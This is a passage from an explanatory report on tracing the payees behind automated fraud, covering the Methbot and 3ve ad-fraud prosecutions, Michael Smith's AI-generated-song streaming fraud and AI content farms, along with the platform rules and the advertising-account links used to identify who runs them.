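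Google and White Ops realised that blocking network addresses would also interrupt 3ve only briefly. They spent months studying it with other companies, without alerting the operators, and passed their findings to law enforcement. The authorities began dismantling the network only after Malaysian police arrested Ovsyannikov in October 2018. Bid requests from the hacked computers fell close to zero within 18 hours of the start of the coordinated takedown.

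### From advertising revenue to bank accounts

Both groups needed bank accounts that other advertising companies would pay into. According to the indictment, Zhukov had advertising networks pay Media Methane's revenue into a company account in the Czech Republic, and used that account to pay for servers and network addresses. This linked the advertising income to the machines that produced the fake views. He also moved $5.4 million from the account to a company account in New Zealand. The U.S. Attorney's Office also lists personal and company accounts in Bulgaria, Russia, the United Kingdom, Latvia and Cyprus.

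The indictment traces one 3ve payment in more detail. On 1 December 2016, an employee of another advertising network sent Ovsyannikov a list of "high filling" publishers' domains and asked him to increase his traffic. The next day Timchenko added ten of the domains to a list titled "New companies for spoofing". In March 2017 that network paid more than $340,000 into the Czech account of Ovsyannikov and Isaev's company, with the note "December revenue".

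The company then wired funds to shell companies that had no website or visible business. Ovsyannikov controlled one of them, and another sent money directly to Isaev. Between July 2016 and May 2017, the Czech account also sent about $1.2 million to Swiss accounts in the name of another company that Ovsyannikov controlled.

The employee who asked for more traffic may not have known it was fake. But an advertising network earns fees on the traffic it passes along, so it benefits from more traffic and has little reason to examine it closely.

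The note "December revenue" also shows how slowly money can move in this business. The fake views sold in milliseconds, but the payment came about three months later. A delay like this gives an advertising network time to check the traffic and refuse to pay. If the network has already paid, its contract may let it claw back the money, for instance by deducting it from the seller's later earnings. Both remedies depend on someone spotting the fraud in time, and deductions no longer work once the seller has emptied its account and left. Recovering the money then takes a court order and often the help of a foreign government.

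### What the payments proved, and what they did not

At trial, prosecutors had to connect Zhukov to the fake visitors, the servers and the money, and they used different evidence for each. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Zhukov* (2023) and the prosecutors' documents show this evidence.

| What prosecutors had to show | Main evidence | Where it came from |
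|---|---|---|
| The visitors were not people | Logs of mouse movements, browser details and times of activity | White Ops and other companies |
| The machines were Zhukov's | Network addresses on his drive matched a list of Methbot addresses | An FBI computer scientist's examination |
| Advertisers had paid | Calculation of payments for advertisements sent to those addresses | Google |
| Zhukov received the proceeds | Invoices, contracts and wire details | Business and bank records |
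| He knew it was fraud | Boasts such as "king of fraud", instructions on imitating people | Messages within the group |

The payments were strong evidence of who had profited. Zhukov conceded that every payment counted from one business partner, Verta Media, could be traced to Methbot through messages, invoices, contracts and wire details. A bank transfer by itself shows only an amount and two parties, but the invoices and messages showed what Verta Media was paying for.

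Zhukov argued instead that some of this income was legitimate because some customers wanted automated visitors, for example to improve their websites' ratings. Bank records couldn't show whether that was true. The trial judge did not believe his testimony and found "zero or close to zero evidence" for the theory. The appeals court upheld the ruling.

Payments also revealed more about owners than about employees. The 3ve part of the indictment traces money to Ovsyannikov and Isaev, but describes Timchenko mainly through his work, such as choosing server companies, adding domains to the spoofing list and logging in to a server that supplied fabricated pages. Ovsyannikov also recorded the whole system in an online spreadsheet, which Timchenko could edit and Isaev could only read. These permissions connected all three accounts to the operation without payment evidence.

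After White Ops published its report, the Methbot group allegedly tried to destroy such evidence by deleting its messages from a project management site and more than 26,000 emails from an account used to register network addresses. One programmer also deleted 96,000 of his own emails. The indictment still quotes messages from the project site, so investigators must have obtained copies. Bank records are harder for suspects to delete because the bank keeps them.

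Google and White Ops helped with the investigation and the takedown, and the Miami Herald reported that a company with operations in Florida had given investigators information about Zhukov. Hundreds of advertisers and agencies had paid for the fake views, which gave the industry a shared reason to cooperate.

### Arrests, sentences and recovered money

Police arrested three of the eight defendants at the request of the United States, first Ovsyannikov in Malaysia and then, in November 2018, Zhukov in Bulgaria and Timchenko in Estonia. The other five, all Russian citizens or residents of Russia, were at large when the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York announced the charges in *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*.

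Ovsyannikov and Timchenko pleaded guilty in September 2019. Zhukov went to trial, and in May 2021 a jury convicted him of wire fraud, money laundering and conspiracy to commit both. In November 2021 the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. The appeals court affirmed the judgment in April 2023.

Isaev was still at large in May 2022, even though prosecutors had traced money to him and knew his name, age and nationality.

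Prosecutors had more success with 3ve's money. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York announced in *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts* that Switzerland had transferred $15.1 million to the US government. The office said the scheme cost businesses more than $29 million, so the recovery was at most about half of the loss. The share was probably smaller, because the indictment gives the same $29 million as the defendants' revenue from January 2016 to May 2017 alone, and the scheme continued until October 2018.

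In the Methbot case, the judge ordered Zhukov to forfeit $3,827,493, which was also about half of the estimated loss. But a forfeiture order doesn't guarantee that the government will collect the money, whereas the Swiss funds had arrived.

The investigation also disrupted an operation without naming anyone behind it. The FBI found more advertising fraud that used servers in Germany and home computers infected with a program called Boaxxe, and it took control of eight internet domains that supported the operation. Google and White Ops link Boaxxe to another branch of 3ve, for which the 2018 indictment charged nobody.

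### Public lists of authorised sellers

The industry's main technical response to domain spoofing was ads.txt, a text file that the trade body IAB Tech Lab introduced in 2017. A publisher puts the file on its own website. Each line names an advertising system and a seller account there that is allowed to sell the site's ad space. *Before & After* (2024), a study of advertising on disinformation sites, explains that a line marked DIRECT indicates that the publisher controls the account. Other lines authorise resellers.

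Suppose a bid request offers space on a newspaper's website through account 999. The buyer's software looks up the newspaper's ads.txt file, finds that account 999 is not listed, and does not bid. Methbot ended before this check existed, but the check can stop the kind of fraud Methbot committed with its blank pages.

Advertising systems publish a second file, sellers.json, which lists the sellers they have approved and each seller's account number. It also identifies each seller as a publisher, which owns the site and receives the money directly, or an intermediary, which resells space for others. According to *Before & After*, each account number corresponds to a single entity that is paid. Someone investigating a suspicious website can therefore look for its payee without a subpoena, though only a bank or the advertising system can confirm who controls the payout account.

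Google and White Ops tested what ads.txt could have done against 3ve. In early 2018, 80.3 percent of 3ve's bid requests came from sellers that the relevant publisher had not authorised, and those requests would have failed if every company had enforced ads.txt. About a fifth of the fake traffic would still have passed the check, because 8.6 percent of requests came from authorised direct sellers and 11 percent from authorised resellers.

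One likely reason is that ads.txt verifies the seller but not the visitor. If a publisher buys traffic that turns out to be bots, the publisher's account is still authorised to sell the advertising space. Google and White Ops saw signs that 3ve sold traffic as well as advertising space on counterfeit pages. Neither file would detect fake visitors on a site that a fraudster really owned, such as a content farm of machine-written articles.

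The files also have no effect unless companies check them. More than 500,000 domains had published ads.txt files by November 2018. *Welcome to the Dark Side* (2023), a study of revenue from advertising fraud, notes that ads.txt assumes that supply-side platforms ignore unauthorised space and that demand-side platforms refuse to buy it. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) reports that earlier research had found relatively low adoption of the standards and serious misrepresentation in them. It concludes that the standards cannot prevent this kind of fraud on their own because enforcement is weak.

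Even an accurate account number can lead to the wrong business. Several websites can sell ad space through one shared account, a practice called pooling. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022) examines how misinformation sites abuse this practice. A buyer who checks such an account may find a respectable company that sells space for many sites. An investigator would then have to ask that company which site earned the money and where the company sent the payment.

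## AI-generated songs and automated listeners: the Michael Smith case

Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, collected royalties for about seven years by using software to stream his own songs. The software played them through thousands of accounts that he controlled on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music, and from late 2018 he used AI-generated songs so that it had enough to play. The companies that paid Smith knew who he was, so investigators did not have to search for the payee, unlike in the advertising cases. Some of those companies suspected fraud as early as 2018.

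The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), an indictment brought by prosecutors in Manhattan, alleges that Smith used up to 10,000 active accounts at a time to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times, earning him more than $10 million. He later pleaded guilty and agreed to forfeit a smaller sum, $8,091,843.64 according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026).

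Smith's automated listeners ran on macros, short pieces of code that kept songs playing in a web browser. He did not use an AI agent, and AI made only the songs, although the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) credits him with "super intelligence technology".

### How fake plays take money from musicians

A streaming service normally sets aside a percentage of its revenue and divides this pool among rights holders in proportion to their plays. Suppose the pool for one month is $1 million and real listeners play 200 million songs. Each play then earns half a cent, and a band with a million plays receives $5,000. If a fraudster adds 10 million fake plays, each play earns only about 0.476 cents. The fraudster collects about $47,600, and the band receives about $4,762.

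The service pays out $1 million either way, so it loses nothing directly and gains the subscription fees for the fake accounts. The musicians bear the loss, but each loses too little to notice.

Songs earn royalties from two kinds of pool, one for the recording and one for the composition. Recording royalties usually reach independent musicians through a distributor, a company that places their music on streaming services. In the United States, composition royalties go partly through performance rights organisations and partly through the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a nonprofit that the U.S. Copyright Office designated under a 2018 law. Streaming services send the MLC money and play counts, and the MLC pays the songwriters. Federal rules exclude manipulated plays from these payments, so the MLC has legal grounds to withhold royalties for such plays. Smith owned all the rights to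 his AI songs and could claim both kinds of royalty.

Smith's lawyers called the losses "a drop in an ocean" and argued that no individual artist had suffered meaningful harm, according to Novaknown. The judge replied, "The victims are the artists." The harm to any one artist may not have been meaningful, but the losses add up to everything Smith took.

### The scheme's arithmetic

On 20 October 2017 Smith emailed himself an estimate of what his operation could earn. The indictment gives every input:

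- 52 cloud computing accounts, each running 20 streaming accounts, made 1,040 streaming accounts.
- Each account could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 plays.
- At half a cent per play, the daily royalties came to $3,307.20.
- Over 365 days, that made $1,207,128.

The multiplication is correct. The number of plays is also plausible, since an account that played nonstop would reach 636 plays a day by spending about two minutes and 16 seconds on each song.

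Smith wrote the email containing this estimate a year before he began streaming AI songs, and he later had almost ten times as many accounts, though Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* presents the estimate as the peak of the operation. If 10,000 accounts had all played at the 2017 rate and earned half a cent per play, they would have brought in about $11.6 million a year. That is more than prosecutors say he made in seven years, so he can't have run that many accounts at that rate for long.

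In a June 2019 email, Smith reported earning about $110,000 a month, close to the 2017 estimate. In a February 2024 email, he boasted that his music had generated over 4 billion plays and $12 million since 2019, or about 0.3 cents per play rather than half a cent. He had a reason to exaggerate, and the forfeited sum is about a third lower than the $12 million he claimed.

Smith needed AI because the services looked for songs with suspicious numbers of plays. Dividing 661,440 daily plays among 100 songs gives each more than 6,600 plays a day, while dividing them among 100,000 songs gives each fewer than seven. Smith said in October 2018 that he needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". He had already tried using a music publicist's catalogue and selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs.

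Melissa Morgia of IFPI, the international record industry federation, called AI "the ultimate enabler" of streaming fraud at a February 2025 panel reported by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Morgia argued that AI lets fraudsters avoid attention while operating on a profitable scale.

### What Smith paid for and who paid him

Smith used invented names for the listeners and his own for the royalties. The table summarises the payments that prosecutors describe.

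| Payment | Other party | Name used |
|---|---|---|
| Spent: email addresses | Sellers of accounts in bulk | Often invented people |
| Spent: subscriptions | Streaming services | Invented people, grouped into families |
| Spent: debit cards | A financial company in Manhattan | Smith's company, with invented people as its employees |
| Spent: songs | An AI music company | Smith |
| Earned: recording royalties | Streaming services, through distributors | Smith |
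| Earned: composition royalties | The MLC and performance rights organisations | Smith |

Smith bought family plans because they cost less per user. In May 2017 he told a helper to "make up names and addresses" and to make sure that everyone in a family shared an address and was over 18. He also paid people abroad to type in the registrations. The accounts connected through virtual private networks, which hid that he ran them all from his home.

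At the rates Smith estimated, each account earned about $95 a month, so even a $10 monthly subscription would have returned more than nine times its cost. CMU's *American man pleads guilty to multi million dollar streaming fraud* explains that fraudsters can often take out more in royalties than they pay for subscriptions, until someone catches them.

The songs came from an AI music company whose chief executive appears in the indictment as an unnamed co-conspirator. The company contracted in February 2019 to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for the greater of $2,000 or 15 percent of the streaming revenue. Four months later, Smith wrote that the chief executive and a music promoter were each receiving 10 percent, or about $11,000 a month. The audio files had random letters and numbers for names when they arrived. Smith gave them randomly generated titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and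 credited them to artists such as "Calm Knuckles".

The debit cards connected the fake listeners to Smith, who received the royalties. Between about 2020 and 2023, he moved more than $1.3 million in royalties to a bank account in the name of SMH Entertainment, and from there to the card company. The cards paid for the accounts that played his songs.

None of the companies along this route could easily see all of it. A streaming service saw subscribers with different names and cards. The card company knew that a single customer funded those cards, but it had no play counts. The bank saw payments to the card company, but not what the cardholders did with their subscriptions. Prosecutors can subpoena all of these companies and combine their records. They also charged Smith with money laundering conspiracy because he had used the proceeds of the fraud to pay for more fake accounts.

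### Warnings and denials

The first warning in the indictment dates from 6 March 2018, before Smith had any AI songs. A distributor told him one of his songs showed signs of streaming abuse. He asked it to release the song anyway and promised he had no intention of committing fraud. In October the same distributor wrote that several stores had reported abuse and that it planned to remove all his releases. Smith replied, "This is absolutely wrong and crazy!"

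Novaknown argues that the October warning taught Smith how to avoid another. The order of events that month is unclear, and he may have planned to spread out his plays before he received the warning. But he was almost certainly adapting to the companies' checks by 26 December, when he emailed two co-conspirators that they needed many more songs quickly to get around "the anti fraud policies these guys are all using now".

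In March 2019 a streaming service told another distributor that it believed Smith had faked plays. Smith then wrote to the service directly, demanding that it restore his music and complaining that it had withheld his money. So at least one service had stopped some payments by then, but the dispute seems to have concerned only two albums, and the wider scheme continued. By Smith's own counts, his AI songs had 88 million plays by June 2019 and over 4 billion by February 2024, so about 98 percent of the plays came after these warnings.

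The MLC halted its payments in March and April 2023. Music Business Worldwide reports that the MLC had questioned how Smith could produce so much music so quickly. His representatives insisted that he wrote the songs himself ("Mike is the 'human' author!") and that any promotion came from companies that also worked for the major labels.

Smith's huge catalogue protected him from checks on individual songs, but it made him stand out to an organisation that paid songwriters. A check on total plays per payee could also have exposed him. According to Novaknown, his songs had 80.9 million plays on YouTube Music family plans in April 2023, compared with 9.3 million for Taylor Swift's entire catalogue.

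The MLC says it identified the fraud early. The scheme was about six years old by then, though it had started before the law that created the MLC's role. The MLC's halt covered only the composition royalties that pass through it. Prosecutors say the scheme continued into 2024, and nothing in their account suggests that the services stopped paying for the recordings in 2023.

### Why six and a half years passed before the charges

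Police arrested Smith on 4 September 2024, according to *A musician siphoned $10 million in royalties after using AI* (Neumeister, 2024). The arrest came six and a half years after the first warning and about 18 months after the MLC began withholding money. Finding out who was collecting the royalties did not take that long, but proving that he was behind the fake plays was harder.

A musician can profit from fake plays without having ordered them, because a promoter he hires may use bots without telling him. Smith used this excuse in 2019, when he said he had worked with promotion companies "who claim to be legitimate". He also kept asking his accusers for proof. A distributor whose only evidence was unusual play counts could not have disproved his story.

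Prosecutors could show from Smith's emails that he knew the plays were fake, and from the payments for the debit cards that he had funded the automated listeners.

The need for proof explains the delay in prosecuting Smith better than it explains the continued payments. A company can drop a customer on much weaker evidence than a criminal court requires. Under its terms, the distributor that warned Smith in 2018 could decide "in [its] sole discretion" what counted as manipulation. But neither the distributors nor the services had a strong financial reason to be strict, since other musicians bore the loss. Smith also dealt with at least three distributors, so losing one did not cut him off from the services. As late as 3 March 2023, he promised a distributor in Florida that he would not fake any plays.

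Stricter companies would also make more mistakes. If a service withholds royalties whenever it detects bot plays, it will punish some musicians whose promoters deceived them, and perhaps some whom a rival has targeted with fake plays.

### The plea and the sentence

Smith first pleaded not guilty to three charges, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. On 19 March 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries at most five years. Music Business Worldwide reported at the time that the legal status of the AI company's chief executive and the promoter was not public.

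On 6 October 2026 Judge John Koeltl sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison; prosecutors had sought at least 46. The sentence also includes two years of supervised release, according to *AI로 음악 만들고 재생은 봇으로...100억대 스트리밍 사기 美 남성 징역형* (정, 2026).

*Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) describes the case as the first conviction for streaming fraud in the United States. The defence had argued that publicity alone would deter others. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that a "perceived lack of a legal risk" encouraged the practice. A Danish court had already imposed a longer sentence over a much smaller catalogue. In February 2025 it increased a man's sentence from 18 to 24 months for faking plays of 689 tracks.

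The forfeiture order may not return much money soon. Smith told the court that he hoped to work in audio production after prison to pay back the $8 million, which suggests that he no longer has most of it. A payment hold avoids this problem because the money never leaves the company that owes it.

### What services and distributors do now

AI-generated songs are now so common that Smith's catalogue would attract less attention. In July 2026 they made up more than half of daily uploads to the French streaming service Deezer for the first time (Belfiore, 2026). By October Deezer was receiving close to 90,000 AI-generated songs a day, but they accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of listening, the Korean news site Wikitree reported (송, 2026). Even if Smith's supplier had delivered 10,000 songs a week, that would be less than 2 percent of the AI-generated songs Deezer now receives.

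Deezer uses software to detect fully AI-generated songs. It has kept more than 42 million of them out of its recommendations and labelled over 14 million albums, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). It also plans, by the end of 2026, to let users exclude such music from their searches.

These measures would not have stopped Smith's bots, which played songs he had chosen, not recommended ones. A label could have helped the MLC in 2023, when his representatives were denying that he used AI. But an AI label doesn't prove that the plays are fake, because people listen to this music too. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 57 percent of people have fully AI-generated songs in their playlists, according to Deezer's data, although 74 percent of streaming users surveyed thought they had none.

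Deezer's new deletion rules address the problem more directly. The company announced in July that it would remove songs connected with fraud and songs that nobody had played for several months. The second rule would remove abandoned uploads but not a catalogue like Smith's, because his bots kept playing it.

Cooke lists know-your-customer checks by services and distributors among the industry's defences. Smith's distributors would have learned little from these checks, because they already had his name. The checks are more useful against someone who loses an account with one distributor and applies to another under a different name, provided the two companies compare records.

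## Content farms and the platforms that pay them

Michael Smith's royalties were fraudulent because he had to fake his listeners, but a content farm usually has real readers or viewers. It publishes large amounts of cheap material to attract them and earns money from the advertising they see. The business is older than generative AI, but a language model can now write the articles for almost nothing, and an agent can also choose the topics, add the pictures and publish the result. The supplement seller in the invented case ran a few dozen such websites.

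Prosecutors can rarely bring charges, because most of this material is lawful. The companies that pay for it can still enforce their own rules, and they know where the money goes.

### How a content farm gets paid

A website owner can join AdSense, Google's service for publishers, by copying a few lines of code into each page. The code contains a publisher ID, a number that identifies the account to credit. Google then places advertisements on the pages and pays the account holder a share of the revenue.

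Before paying a publisher, Google asks for a name, a postal address, tax information and a bank account. It mails a code to the address for the publisher to enter, and it can ask for an identity document. *Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2022) explains that each account has a single holder, who may share access with colleagues but cannot transfer the account to another individual.

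YouTube shares advertising revenue with channels in its Partner Program. It pays them through a version of AdSense, so payees go through much the same checks. To join, a channel must first build an audience. Reviewers then examine a sample of its material, such as its newest and most viewed videos.

Meta pays some creators directly for popular posts and videos on Facebook, and asks them for tax details and a bank or PayPal account. But many producers use Facebook only to find readers. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) traced 340 Facebook pages, run largely from Vietnam, that sent people to websites full of invented news. The pages had published 355,296 posts since the start of 2025. In the part of the network devoted to Canadian news, 54 percent of the stories were false or unsupported. The websites earned money through Google's advertising systems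 and other automated exchanges, so an investigator looking for the payee would have to ask Google or the companies that run those exchanges instead of Meta.

All these checks establish who will receive the money, but not who runs the site or whether a person or an agent writes the articles.

### The rules and the penalties

Google's policy on "scaled content abuse", announced in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), bans producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings. An older rule covered "automatically generated content", but light human editing could disguise machine-written text, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*. The new rule applies whether people, software or both produced the pages. Google has never published how many pages it takes to break the rule.

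Google enforces the policy through an automated system called SpamBrain, which demotes sites without notice, and through human reviewers, who can impose a "manual action" that comes with a written notice and a right of appeal. Google's rules for publishers also prohibit its advertisements on pages that violate the search policies. Since December 2024, Google has rejected advertisements that lead to sites it has removed from search through a manual action. After a single finding against it, a site can therefore lose its visitors from Google, its income from Google's advertisements and its ability to buy more visitors there.

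Some content farms now write for chatbots as well as search engines, hoping to influence what the chatbots recommend. In May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also cover the AI-generated answers in its search results, PPC Land reported.

YouTube's equivalent rule dates from July 2025, when the company renamed its policy on "repetitious content" and called it "inauthentic content". The YouTube help page defined this as mass-produced or repetitive material, including videos "easily replicable at scale". In July 2026 YouTube divided the policy into three categories:

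- generic or repetitive content;
- "unsatisfying or off-putting" content, such as unrelated AI clips joined together to shock viewers;
- AI personas that pose as human experts on subjects such as health, law, finance or politics.

An AI "doctor" recommending the invented joint supplement would fall into the last category. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) describes the change as a tightening, but Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026) reports that only the wording is new. Digiday's *YouTube's AI slop crackdown has creators concerned, marketers cheering* reports that YouTube had also called the 2025 change a "minor update". If YouTube already refused to pay for such videos, comparing the periods before and after either change would not cleanly test the rule's effect.

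The main penalties affect different parts of the business.

| Penalty | What the producer loses | What the producer may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of monetization (demonetization) | The platform's future payments | The audience, and income from sponsors or product sales |
| Removal from search | Visitors from Google, and Google's advertisements on the offending pages | Visitors from social media, and advertisements from other companies |
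| Withheld payment | Earnings the platform has not yet paid | Everything it has already paid |
| Account closure | The account and its audience | The material, and perhaps other accounts |

YouTube's monetization rules let it delay payment for up to 90 days while it investigates. It can also deduct past earnings from an unpaid balance or future payments, but, as with advertising networks, this works only while the producer still has payments coming.

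### Whether enforcement works

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has counted AI content farms since 2023. It first found 49, in seven languages, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*. Analysts searched for phrases that chatbots often produce, then used text classification to check that AI had written most or all of each site, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1,000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages* reports a later count of 966. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, gives a total of 3,006 by 17 March 2026.

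NewsGuard counts a site only if there is clear evidence that AI produces a substantial part of its content and strong evidence that nobody supervises it properly. The site must also look like the work of human journalists and fail to disclose its use of AI clearly.

Part of the increase comes from better detection. Searching for stray chatbot phrases finds only careless producers, but NewsGuard (2026) now also uses detection software from Pangram Labs. The Decoder reported that the count had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Doubling to about 3,000 in a year requires an average of only 125 new sites a month, so either growth accelerated sharply towards the end or the software found sites that analysts had missed. Even the latest total is probably far too low, since one French journalist, Jean-Marc Manach, has found about 4,000 AI-generated news sites, according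 to Press Gazette.

*AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) uses data from DoubleVerify, which measures advertising for companies that buy it. It reports that the number of low-quality AI sites rose more than fivefold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while traffic to them quadrupled. Average traffic per site therefore fell by about a fifth or more. Monthly requests for advertisements on such pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. Because advertising space offered in a request can go unsold, these figures don't show how much the sites earned.

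The September figure came after Google's August 2026 spam update, which reportedly focused on mass-produced AI material (Montti, 2026, *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*). The update evidently didn't end the business, but requests might have risen even higher without it.

Individual producers have suffered much larger losses. In 2023 the marketer Jake Ward described using AI to publish about 1,800 articles for the startup Causal, on topics copied from a competitor's website. Rijo cites figures showing that Causal's traffic fell 69 percent in ten weeks, from about 610,000 visits at the start of October to 190,000. The drop came before the 2024 policy and may have had several causes, but it suggests how heavily such a site can depend on Google.

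YouTube terminated 11 large AI channels, and five others lost all their videos, according to IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?*. The 16 channels had about 4.7 billion views combined. An outside estimate put their advertising revenue at $10 million a year, but only YouTube and the owners know the true figure. Other networks kept operating. In March 2026, DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* described a coordinated group of channels with synthetic presenters and invented headlines about the war in Ukraine.

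There is less evidence on how quickly producers return after a penalty. The Star's *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics* (2026) reports that the news agency AFP identified a group of Facebook pages that published false Australian political news, and that a new page called "AU News Today" began publishing similar stories in mid-February 2026. Different people may have run the new page, since the format is easy to copy. The network that Lavigne and colleagues studied created and renamed its pages in batches, so it could probably replace a lost page easily.

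YouTube forbids people who have lost monetization from using new or existing channels to get around the penalty. To enforce this, it has to recognise when the same person is behind another channel, and a matching bank account or tax number is much better evidence of that than a similar style of video.

### Linking websites through an advertising account

A publisher ID is visible in a page's source code, so outsiders can search for other pages that carry it. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, did this while investigating a clickbait network based in Germany. It used DNSLytics, a service that indexes these IDs, and found the same AdSense ID on three websites: captain-planet.net, medizin-heute.net and unserplanet.net. It then confirmed this in each site's source code.

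The method works because the code determines which account gets paid. A producer can invent a different name and design for every site, but has to use an account that pays out. Using separate accounts would hide the connection, but the producer would have to pass Google's checks for each one.

Papadogiannakis and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. In April 2021 they visited 962,000 of the most popular websites and found AdSense numbers on about 87,000. Almost 88 percent of the numbers appeared on only one site. The researchers combined these numbers with other Google codes, such as those that measure traffic, and gave more weight to pairs of sites that shared several codes. This produced 2,369 groups of about 11,000 websites in total.

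The researchers checked groups by hand and confirmed that 112 of them, with more than 1,280 sites, each had a single legal owner. One group consisted of over 140 musicians' websites owned by subsidiaries of Warner Music Group. These owners were easy to confirm because they name themselves in copyright and privacy notices, so the result is weaker evidence that the method can find people who are hiding.

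Science Feedback writes that each AdSense number is "specific to the owner", but the owner of the account may not own the website. Unrelated sites can share a number, as with pooled accounts in the advertising auctions. Ten numbers in the 2021 sample together appeared on more than 4,200 websites, mostly because intermediaries such as Ezoic put their own number on their customers' sites. The number belonging to Blogger, Google's blogging service, appeared on more than 364,000 websites, so two blogs that share it may be otherwise unrelated.

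An investigator should therefore check how many sites carry a number before relying on it. Three sites with similar subjects, as in the German case, suggest common ownership much more strongly than three thousand unrelated ones. Other shared codes also help, but Adalytics' *Using network analysis to identify related websites* recommends combining several signals because a single shared Google Analytics code doesn't prove common ownership. Producers sometimes leave unusual clues. Researchers linked more than 200 AI-generated sites to one group whose prompts were still visible in the sites' code, according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026).

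The number in a site's advertising code can also belong to a different site. DFRLab's *Coordinated Bulgarian Facebook network amplifies fabricated for-profit political content* (2026) examined dailystandart.com, which published invented stories about Russia and Bulgaria, often at exact ten-minute intervals. Its ads came from Adskeeper, which requires sites to have 3,000 visitors a day. An outside traffic service estimated that dailystandart.com had about 36. DFRLab suspects that the operators got approval for a busier site and then copied its code. If so, the number would lead to the account behind the busier site, which would help an investigator who can obtain Adskeeper's records. But the traffic estimate could be wrong for such a small site, or Adskeeper may not have enforced its minimum.

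Even a correct link leads only to an account. The public sellers.json files sometimes list the account holder's name, but Google lets publishers remain confidential. When they do, outsiders need Google's cooperation or a subpoena to identify them.

### Buying an audience and borrowing a payee

A producer can buy an audience instead of building one. In *Chameleon Channels*, Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025) monitored Fameswap, a marketplace for social media accounts, from October 2024 to March 2025. They tracked 4,641 YouTube channels offered for sale, checking each about every three days. YouTube gives every channel a permanent identifier, so the researchers could follow a channel even after a buyer changed its name and replaced its videos. One channel with 1.19 million subscribers had published videos of entertaining facts, made mostly with AI tools, and later became a political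 news channel.

The market recorded sales of more than $1 million in six months. Of the resold channels, 53 percent published material on sensitive subjects that YouTube regulates, such as politics and finance, often without penalty. YouTube permits much of this material, so publishing it doesn't necessarily break its rules. The channels also tended to gain subscribers after changing identity. In a separate sample of about 1.4 million channels, the researchers estimated that 0.25 percent, or roughly 3,500, changed identity within three months.

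Facebook has a similar trade. ISD's *Conspiracy Clickbait* (2022) described a lucrative black market in used pages and groups. It also described a network linked to people in Vietnam that appeared to be using conspiracy theories to build American audiences, probably to sell them.

Someone who buys a channel can connect a different payment account, which gives YouTube a new name to check, or arrange for the seller to keep collecting the money and pass it on. A producer can also pay someone with a clean record to open an account using their own bank details. This stand-in will pass identity checks because the documents are real. Investigators would then have to follow the money from the stand-in's bank account or persuade the stand-in to talk.

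The sale also leaves records. Fameswap holds the buyer's money until the seller hands over the account, and it accepts PayPal, bank transfers and cryptocurrency. It checks that the seller controls the channel by asking them to add a random string of characters to the channel's description. This check doesn't establish the seller's identity, but a PayPal or bank payment may lead investigators to the buyer.

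### When the owner is already known

Some producers make no effort to hide. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report that Brown Brothers Media, founded by three brothers, bought established news sites and filled them with many thousands of AI-generated articles a month. They also found plagiarism and invented authors. In a press release announcing one of its acquisitions, the company boasted of 50 million page views a month.

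Much of the traffic appeared to come from Google, whose news service often put the company's articles at the top of its recommendations. Google gave the reporters a generic comment when they first approached it, and seemed to take no lasting action until after they published their investigation on 17 September 2026. By 30 September the company had stopped publishing, at least temporarily, as Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*.

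The owners' names were already known. The business stopped after publicity and, apparently, a loss of traffic, without any court holding anyone responsible. Copyright holders could sue over the plagiarism, but publishing dull or repetitive AI articles is generally legal. A platform can enforce its contract by refusing to pay for them, but it can also choose not to.

### What the platforms gain

Google and YouTube keep part of the revenue from the ads they place, including ads beside mass-produced material. They argue that such material is bad for business in the long run. YouTube warns in its rules that all creators earn less when advertisers lose trust in the service, and Google says it uses human oversight, automated systems and tools for advertisers to protect its customers.

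Critics doubt that this is enough. ProPublica calls Google's display advertising network one of the world's most lucrative "black boxes", in which publishers of banned sites can easily keep collecting money from unsuspecting brands. It attributes advertisers' continued spending to Google's dominance of the market. Google spokesperson Michael Aciman replied that publisher confidentiality is not associated with abuse. Outsiders can't easily test that claim without knowing who the confidential publishers are.

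Sadeghi and colleagues argue that brands will keep funding content farms unless they themselves exclude untrustworthy sites. NewsGuard sells data for this purpose, so it has a financial interest in the argument.

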